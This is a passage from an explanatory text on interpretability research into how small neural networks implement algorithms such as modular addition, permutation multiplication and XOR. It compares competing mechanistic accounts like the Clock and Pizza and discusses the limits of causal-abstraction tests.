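*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) traces the circles to the symmetries of addition, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. But the circle doesn't determine how the network combines two numbers. The identities require it to multiply a value for *a* by a value for *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that can depend on another position.

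### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without that kind of multiplication. They trained a transformer whose attention weights were the same for every input, so it could only add the two numbers' embeddings (the rows of values that represent them inside the network). It still learned to add modulo 59, and the numbers' embeddings still lay on circles. Zhong and colleagues call its procedure the *Pizza*.

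The Pizza starts by averaging the two points. By another pair of identities, the midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle unless the two numbers are equal. It points at half the angle of the sum, or in the opposite direction when the first factor is negative. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The region closest to each line consists of two opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

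The network still has to get from half the angle to the whole angle. It can do this with absolute values, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and the difference between the two sides is never more than about 0.17. With *t* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first gives roughly cos *w*(*a* + *b*), multiplied by the size of the first factor. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. ReLU units can supply the absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of one network without attention and found 44 hidden units at work on a single circle, whose combined output followed a cosine closely.

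Comparing the result with each possible answer, as in the Clock, gives

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The only difference from the Clock is the factor at the front, which depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. With *p* = 7 and *w* = 2π/7, this factor is about 0.90 for 2 + 3 and 0.22 for 0 + 3. The table gives the scores of all seven possible answers under both formulas.

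| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3, Clock | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 3, Pizza | −0.20 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 3, Clock | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 0 + 3, Pizza | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

Both procedures choose 5 for the first sum and 3 for the second, and they agree on the other 47 pairs too. This is because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, and for odd *p* the factor is never zero. The Clock and the Pizza are therefore functionally equivalent on the whole domain if the output is the chosen answer, but not if it is the list of scores.

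What counts as the network's output depends on what the observer can see. Suppose a network multiplies its scores by 10 and converts them to probabilities with softmax. The Clock then gives the right answer a probability of 96 per cent for both 2 + 3 and 0 + 3. The Pizza gives it 94 per cent for 2 + 3 but only 49 per cent for 0 + 3. Someone who sees the probabilities can tell the two procedures apart without examining the network's internals.

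### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to compare the network with constant attention to an ordinary transformer of the same size. For the first, *gradient symmetry*, they calculated the direction in which a small shift of each input's embedding would raise a given score fastest. They then measured how closely the two inputs' directions matched, averaged over 100 random combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*.

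The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings of *a* and *b*, so the direction of change that most increases the output for an answer *c* is the same for both embeddings. In the Clock's formula, this direction has the angle *w*(*c* − *b*) for *a*'s embedding and *w*(*c* − *a*) for *b*'s. The cosine similarity between the two directions is cos *w*(*a* − *b*), which is 1 when *a* equals *b* and averages to zero over all pairs.

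The other measurement, *distance irrelevance*, uses only the score the network gives the correct answer for each pair. The researchers group these scores by the difference between *a* and *b*, find the average spread within a group, and divide it by the spread over all pairs. For an ideal Pizza the result is 0, because every pair with the same difference gets the same score. They treat values up to about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher values as typical of the Clock.

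| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention fits the Pizza well. The ordinary transformer is clearly different, but it isn't an ideal Clock. An ideal Clock would have a gradient symmetry of about zero and would give every right answer the same score, whereas this network's scores varied with *a* + *b*. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network's last step, the comparison with each possible answer, was imperfect.

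Keeping only one circle in the embeddings of the constant-attention network reduced its accuracy to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. In the ordinary transformer, accuracy with a single circle didn't depend on the difference between *a* and *b*.

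### From one procedure to the other

To find out when training produces each procedure, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. They replaced the attention weights *M* with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

where *J* consists entirely of ones. If α is 0, attention is constant, and if α is 1, it is ordinary. Among networks with circular embeddings, low values of α mostly gave Pizzas and high values mostly gave Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a higher α to switch to the Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of a network's parts. Extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but does less for attention, so it favours the procedure that needs no multiplication.

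The architecture affects how likely a network is to learn each algorithm but doesn't determine which one it learns. After several attempts with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues got a network that they classified as a Pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. In one run that didn't end as a Pizza, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

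The contrast between Clock and Pizza covers only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. About 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

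### Several procedures in one network

The Pizza algorithm with a single circle is unreliable when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, it fails when the numbers are exactly opposite. For example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Adding more circles helps because each arranges the numbers differently. Modulo 7, the factor for 0 and 3 is only 0.22 when *k* is 1, but 0.62 when *k* is 3. For 2 and 3, it drops from 0.90 to 0.22. A network that adds the scores from both circles has at least one reasonably strong score for each pair.

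The constant-attention network had three main circles, and each of them had a partner that Zhong and colleagues call an *accompanying pizza*. The partner uses twice the angle for every number and needs no absolute values, because the midpoint on a doubled circle already has the whole angle of the sum. Its score for *c* is

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 0 + 3 modulo 7, the factor at the front is 0.90, so the partner is strong where the main circle is weak. For 2 + 3, the factor is −0.62, so the partner gives the right answer the lowest score, and the main circle has to outweigh the partner.

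In the trained network, the three main circles alone got 99.7 per cent of sums right, the three partners alone got 16.7 per cent, and all six together got every sum right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early to make up for the weak pairs, and that training later shrinks their role. They also suggest that networks near the transition may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, in which case no single algorithm describes the whole network.

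### A torus and a circle

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer don't use different algorithms after all. They start with the shape of the problem. A pair of numbers corresponds to two independent angles, and the set of all pairs of angles forms a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. The answer is a single angle, so it lies on a circle. In coordinates, modular addition is the map

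$$\big((x, y),\ (u, v)\big) \mapsto (xu - yv,\ xv + yu)$$

where (*x*, *y*) is the point for *a* and (*u*, *v*) is the point for *b*. These are the identities from the Clock again. Their hypothesis is that all the networks approximate this one map and differ only in the shapes they pass through on the way.

The argument relies on a model of the hidden units. Before the ReLU step, a *simple neuron* has the value

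$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, the value becomes

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi,$$

which depends on *a* and *b* only through the sum of their two points. All the units for one circle then contain the same information as the midpoint, and together they form a filled disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the units form a torus. Neither case produces the Clock, whose points would lie on a circle at this stage.

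Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined Zhong and colleagues' two example networks, a Pizza and a Clock. Zhong and colleagues show one circle from each network. For that circle, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation between hidden units, and the result was a disc in both networks. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

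They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of inputs activated each hidden unit most. With constant and with ordinary attention, these pairs mostly had *a* close to *b*, which is what equal shifts produce. A statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and at least 0.17 between either of them and the side-by-side network. Counting the holes in each shape, which distinguishes discs, circles and tori, gave the same grouping.

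This is strong evidence that ordinary attention doesn't usually lead to a pure Clock, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of transformer do the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found a large difference between the two in gradient symmetry, calculated over all combinations of inputs, with a distance of 0.77, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They emphasise that individual networks overlap and that neither measurement always separates the types. They also report that a few units in the ordinary transformers responded to the sum of the angles, as a Clock requires, and conclude that attention was doing some weak multiplication. So ordinary transformers may lie between the two procedures, mostly closer to the Pizza.

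*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives the original account, in which the learned algorithm uses trigonometric identities to carry out modular addition.

### One abstract algorithm

An earlier paper by much of the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues more broadly that transformers and simpler networks all carry out an approximate version of the *Chinese remainder theorem*. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, suppose an answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4. The first remainder allows 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the second allows 1, 5 and 9, so the answer must be 5.

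A prime number such as 7 has no smaller factors to divide by, but circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the earlier example, 0 + 3 modulo 7, the answer is 3. Its neighbours are 2 and 4 on the circle with *k* = 1, and 5 and 1 on the circle with *k* = 3, where the numbers run 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. Even if each circle only narrows the answer down to 3 and its neighbours, 3 is the only number that fits both. McCracken and colleagues call such groups of neighbours *approximate cosets*, after the *cosets* of group theory, which for modular addition are sets of numbers with the same remainder.

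They also calculated how many circles a network needs. If it chooses them at random and adds the Clock's scores, their theorem guarantees with probability ρ that the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, as long as the number of circles *m* satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 59, six circles are enough for a lead of a tenth with probability 95 per cent. For a modulus a hundred times as large, nine are enough. The number of circles in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. One exception was a type of network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used nearly every possible circle, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why the change happens.

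Other evidence comes from fitting simple waves to the hidden units. In networks with one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could usually replace the first layer's units with these waves without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders, as expected if they were approximating the Chinese remainder theorem.

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a linked list or in some other way. At this level of abstraction, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to implement the same step. Their claim is therefore compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues, who asked how a network combines two points on a circle. The later paper's claim that the Clock hardly ever occurs is a different kind of claim, because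 finding ordinary transformers that run the Clock would refute it.

As with sorting programs, which level of description to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who wants to know how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus can use the abstract description, which covers both procedures. But that description doesn't predict which sums the network will be least certain about, because it leaves out whether the scores shrink as the two numbers move apart.

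### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks trained to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this multiplication in a *group*. Modular addition is another example, in which the rearrangements are turns of a clock face. The network receives the labels of two rearrangements and must output the label of their combination.

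Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks with one hidden layer do this by multiplying matrices. The network would turn each rearrangement *a* into a matrix ρ(*a*), calculate ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*), and give each candidate *c* the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes *c*, and tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's main diagonal. If *c* is correct, the three matrices cancel out and the trace is as large as possible. For modular addition, ρ(*a*) is a rotation by the angle *wa* and the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the Clock is a special case.

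In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Discarding the rest did not harm the network's performance. They also reported finding the entries of the product matrix in the hidden layer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found units that in effect check where individual books end up. Suppose a unit tests whether book 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves book 1 to some place, and the second moves the book in some place to place 5. Book 1 ends up in place 5 only if those two places are the same.

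A unit can test whether two places match by adding 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the first place, and subtracting the corresponding number for the second. The total is zero only if they match. Because ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, a second unit with the signs reversed is needed to detect those. Twenty-five such tests, one for each book and place, identify the whole rearrangement. Other units divide the rearrangements in less obvious ways, for example by whether they take an even or odd number of swaps.

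The two proposals predict much the same scores. One of the two kinds of matrix that Chughtai and colleagues found has a trace that is one less than the number of books *c* puts in the right place. That number is also how many of the 25 tests *c* and the right answer both pass. Stander and colleagues therefore regard the pattern in the scores as equally good evidence for either proposal. But they couldn't find the matrix products in the hidden layer, except in the trivial case of even and odd rearrangements, where each matrix is a single number.

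They then tested their account by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of the values from both inputs should make no difference, because a total of zero stays zero, and accuracy remained perfect. Reversing the signs for only one input should break the check for zero, and accuracy fell to zero. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit compute what previously took two. Without retraining, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell, an improvement that matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect.

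In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both groups missed part of the structure. In their account, the matrices appear in the weights, but they shuffle a small fixed set of vectors. For five books, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden unit uses two vectors from the set, *b* and *b*′. If the combined rearrangement takes *b*′ to *b*, the unit outputs zero. Otherwise the unit may become active, and it then counts most heavily against the candidates that would take *b*′ to *b*. The network therefore uses the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues to carry out the kind of test Stander and colleagues described.

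Wu and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they could help to prove that a network is accurate. Their program builds an idealised network from an explanation and calculates how much higher the right answer scores than any other answer for each pair of inputs. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If that difference is too small to put another answer ahead, the real network must be right. Testing the network on all 14,400 pairs would also prove its accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster.

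The proof based on their own explanation ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They got no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. The weaker guarantees for the other 55 per cent could mean that the explanation doesn't fit those networks or that the proof is too cautious.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations, so the conjecture remains open for other groups.

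## Whether looking inside a network settles which algorithm it runs

The three groups that studied networks trained on permutations could inspect every weight, and they still gave three different accounts of the algorithm. But looking inside does rule out many possibilities that outputs alone can't rule out. An observer who sees only the lamp can never tell the parity machine from the four-state counter. Someone who opens the box can tell them apart by pressing *b* twice, because only the parity machine will be back in its starting state.

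### Two networks with the same outputs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built a similar pair out of small networks whose units make random errors. (They are a different group from the He and colleagues who applied Marr's levels to neural networks.) Each unit is either on or off, and all units update at the same time.

One network is recurrent. Each of its four units reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is that unit's state two steps later. The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7 per cent of the time. Its input is also the starting state of unit 1, and its output is the state of unit 3 two steps later.

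Without errors, both networks would return their input. This is obvious for the chain. In the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 each read unit 1 and two others at the first step, and unit 1 combines their results at the second. The total therefore includes unit 1's starting state three times and every other unit's twice. Only unit 1's state affects whether the total is odd, so the output equals the input.

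To compare the errors, let a unit's fidelity be 2*p* − 1, where *p* is its chance of being right. The fidelity is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a unit that never errs, and fidelities multiply when a result depends on several units. For the recurrent network and the chain, the products are

$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.155 \approx 0.394 \times 0.394.$$

The output therefore matches the input about 57.8 per cent of the time in both networks. An experimenter who can only set the input and read the output two steps later cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials they run.

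Recording unit 2 after the first step distinguishes the chain from the recurrent network. In the chain, unit 2 copies the input, while in the recurrent network its state also depends on units 3 and 4.

| Units 3 and 4 at the start | Unit 2 matches the input: chain | Unit 2 matches the input: recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Both on or both off | 69.7% | 80% |
| One on and one off | 69.7% | 20% |

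Even with a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, about 17 trials are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

Recording a network's activity doesn't always settle which algorithm it runs. He and colleagues also studied networks of five such units in which the experimenter can't see two of them. The hidden units' fidelities affect recordings of the visible units only through their product, however long the recordings are. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. A single intervention that sets one of the hidden units by hand is enough to distinguish the two cases.

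In the experiment with 17 trials, the experimenter knows that the network is one of two candidates. Nobody has a list of candidates for a trained network, so researchers have to propose explanations and test them, and several may pass the tests.

### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

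Researchers usually look for an algorithm in one of two ways. Some find a circuit in the network that gives the right answers on its own, then work out what each of its parts computes. Others start from an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tried both methods.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network with all other units and connections removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A unit can often take more than one label. For example, if a unit's value is roughly the sum of its two inputs, it is about 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible pairs. The unit computes OR if we read every value above 0.5 as a 1, and AND if we read only values above 1.5 as a 1. They accepted any set of labels in which each unit's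 label was consistent with those of the units feeding into it, and found an average of 535.8 sets per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Starting from an algorithm, they tested two ways of computing XOR. One checks that *A* or *B* is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only *A* is 1 or only *B* is 1.

| *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* | Not both | Only *A* | Only *B* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
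| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test was an *interchange intervention*, in which the experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces the values of some units with their values from a run on another input. Suppose certain units hold the value of "*A* or *B*", and the experimenter runs the network on 0, 0 with those units' values copied from a run on 1, 1. Both inputs normally give 0. But the algorithm now has a 1 for "*A* or *B*" from the second input and a 1 for "not both" from the first, so the network should output 1. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

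Both algorithms scored 100 per cent. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect ways of matching the two of them to units in the network.

Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different units, so these counts don't mean that the network runs thousands of algorithms. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from an algorithm. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their units, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

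Part of the reason may be that XOR has only four possible inputs, so two explanations have few chances to differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. The problem remains with richer inputs. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

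Choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed the candidates to one in these experiments either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should reject an entirely different algorithm merely because it uses one more unit. They point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling a network. An engineer who wants to change what the network does can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the change.

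### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions test for *causal abstraction*. Here, an algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a way to translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

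The simplest translation gives each variable its own group of units. Networks often spread one piece of information over many units, however, so researchers now usually transform a layer's values first. The transformation, known as an *alignment map*, is an invertible function φ. Suppose that φ turns the layer's values *h* into two parts, *u* and *v*, where *u* stands for the variable of interest, and turns the values from another input into *u*\* and *v*\*. An interchange intervention replaces *u* with *u*\* and converts the result back into values for the layer:

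$$h' = \phi^{-1}(u^*, v).$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer, so no layer loses information.
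- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's values produces that output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values taken from runs on other inputs, as interchange interventions do.

The second and third conditions suggest why the result holds. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough φ can recover the input and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, the inverse of φ can set the layer to values that produce the output the algorithm would give. The alignment map then performs the computation that the test is meant to detect in the network. For example, a network that sorts by tallying numbers would count as running selection sort if it had enough layers. Because every algorithm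 can pass the test, passing it is not evidence for any particular algorithm.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train them. For their first task, they trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. They then tested three algorithms. For two of them, flexible maps reached nearly perfect accuracy at every layer, and more than 80 per cent even in networks with random weights. For the third, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. They think this was because their maps weren't powerful enough.

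The second task, known as *indirect object identification*, was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. With flexible maps, the algorithm fitted perfectly at every size when the weights were still random.

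A model with random weights has no procedure for finding indirect objects, so most of the fit must come from the map. These models can't do the task, so they also violate the theorem's fifth condition. The problem therefore occurs in practice even in cases the proof doesn't cover.

### Restricting the maps

The natural reply is to allow only simple alignment maps. The *linear* maps that researchers normally use rotate or reflect a layer's coordinates. They can find information spread over many units but can't carry out a complicated calculation themselves. With linear maps, the algorithm's fit to the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. We would expect this result if the test measures something about the network.

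Researchers usually justify the restriction to linear maps with the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode information along straight directions in the space of a layer's values. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are not encoded this way. If a network stored a variable in a curved pattern, a linear map could miss it, and a researcher would wrongly reject the algorithm that the network runs. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may have learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't formally justify it. They recommend deciding case by case.

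Another restriction is to require the map to work on unfamiliar inputs. A map that has found a variable the network really uses should also work with new names, but the flexible maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that never appeared in their training data. The test inputs have to differ from the training data in the right way, because the same kind of map generalised well to new sentences when the names were familiar.

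Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, except in parts shown to have no effect. This would rule out some explanations that cover only a convenient subset of units, but more than one explanation might still remain.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should expect their evidence to identify the class of all explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Only someone with a magnet can tell which. Anyone making a claim about a network should therefore specify which tests it relies on and which alternatives those tests leave open. Moore's theorem about identifying a machine except for the names of its states has the same form.

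### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether two networks run the same algorithm. If a large model and a small one do, the researcher can study the small one and apply the findings to both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is.

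Their procedure makes a variant of one network by altering or removing parts that don't affect its answers. It then checks whether the original's internal values are closer to those of its variant or to those of the other network. (Two sets of values are close if a linear formula can approximately predict each from the other.) If the two networks run the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The procedure makes one such comparison for each network in every round. If the variant is closer in *s* comparisons over *n* rounds, the score is

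$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Fifty rounds give 100 comparisons. If the variant is closer in 50 of them, the score is 1. If it is closer in 60, the score is 0.8, and if it is closer in all 100, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list in ascending or descending order and check the result against the numbers from 1 to 10. The other two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva turned each program into a transformer, then generated 100 more networks that ran the same program with different weights and architectures.

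Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted. The measure thus clearly separated sorting from counting, and the intermediate score fits the ordinary view that two different sorting programs still have more in common with each other than with a counting program.

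They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same circuit, but that the two families use different ones. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment because models in the same family also share much of their design and training data, which could make their internal values similar even if their algorithms differed. Two Pythia models also had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva couldn't explain.

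The procedure works without a description of the algorithm, but it requires knowing which parts of a network are safe to alter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies. Their definition of equivalence also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. They note that without restrictions on these maps, almost any network could count as implementing almost any algorithm, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues identified.

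### Turning a transformer into a program

Huang and colleagues, whose sorting program was described above, take the opposite approach and try to write out the full algorithm. Their programs use a version of RASP, the language Weiss and colleagues used for their sorting program.

The method starts by translating the transformer exactly into a program that includes every path information can take through the transformer. The program produces the same outputs as the transformer, provided that a linear operation can replace each layer normalization without affecting the answers. Such a program is usually far too long to read. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most common character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines.

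Huang and colleagues then simplify the program by deleting lines and, where possible, replacing tables of numbers with standard operations. This shortens the four-layer transformer's program to three lines, and a one-layer transformer's program from 56 lines to three. Both simplified programs count each character and output the one with the highest count.

They applied this to transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. The table shows how many programs passed the 90 per cent test used for sorting. This test requires a match at every position of the answer.

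| Kind of task | Tasks on which the transformer coped with longer inputs | Programs extracted | Tasks on which it didn't | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising formal patterns, such as matched brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues expected this pattern because earlier theory had suggested that transformers handle longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. These results suggest that the trained networks often run such programs. A failure to extract a program is harder to interpret. It could mean that the transformer relies on a mix of shortcuts, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also fail when a short program is there, for example because the layer normalizations are hard to replace.

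Their method leaves less room for invention than an unrestricted alignment map, because the program starts as a translation of the network's weights, and each deletion is an intervention whose effect they measure. Different seeds and different penalties on the program's length can still produce different programs, although these are often similar. They extracted two different programs from transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. One combines information about three neighbouring symbols at each position, and the other only selects positions and gathers information from them, with no separate calculation at each position.

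Reading the program also takes human judgement. In the sorting program, no standard operation could replace the step that picks out the number with the most weight. The researchers worked out what that step does by looking at its results on 12 sample inputs.

### What a network learns quickly

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), suggest looking at how quickly a network learns related tasks, rather than at its answers on the original task or its internal parts. They took the idea from psychology. In the 1940s, Edward Tolman argued that animals that had wandered around a maze must have learned a map of it, because they later learned a route between two points faster.

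Their simplest example is the function 2*x* + 2. A network could double *x* and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result. Both procedures always give the same answer, but they would have to be changed in different ways to compute a new function.

| New function | Changes to "double, then add 2" | Changes to "add 1, then double" |
|---|---|---|
| 4*x* + 2 | Multiply by 4 instead of 2 | Add 0.5 instead of 1, and multiply by 4 instead of 2 |
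| 4*x* + 4 | Multiply by 4 instead of 2, and add 4 instead of 2 | Multiply by 4 instead of 2 |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4*x* + 2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4*x* + 4 faster.

Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks on the original function and then retrained each on six pairs of new functions like these. They assigned a procedure to a network if at least five of the six pairs indicated that procedure. This rule classified 54 networks as adding first and 13 as doubling first, and left 33 unclassified. If a coin toss had decided each pair, the rule would have classified only about 22 networks.

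So the networks differ in a consistent way, but it isn't clear that they use different algorithms. Accuracy, internal values and weights predicted the classification poorly or not at all. Both intermediate results, *x* + 1 and 2*x*, could be read from every hidden layer, as expected, since each is a simple function of the input. Similarly, learning speed divided most of the networks trained to classify images of shapes into two groups, but the usual ways of looking inside them didn't recover the division.

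The hardest case for the proposal is a tiny network that Morrison and colleagues built by hand. It multiplies *x* by a weight of 2 and then adds a second weight, also 2, so anyone reading it would say that it doubles first. With ordinary training, it learned 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4, as expected. With a training rule that also pulls the two weights towards each other, it learned 4*x* + 4 faster, probably because that function needs both weights to be 4. By the learning-speed test, then, the same network doubles first under one training rule and adds first under the other.

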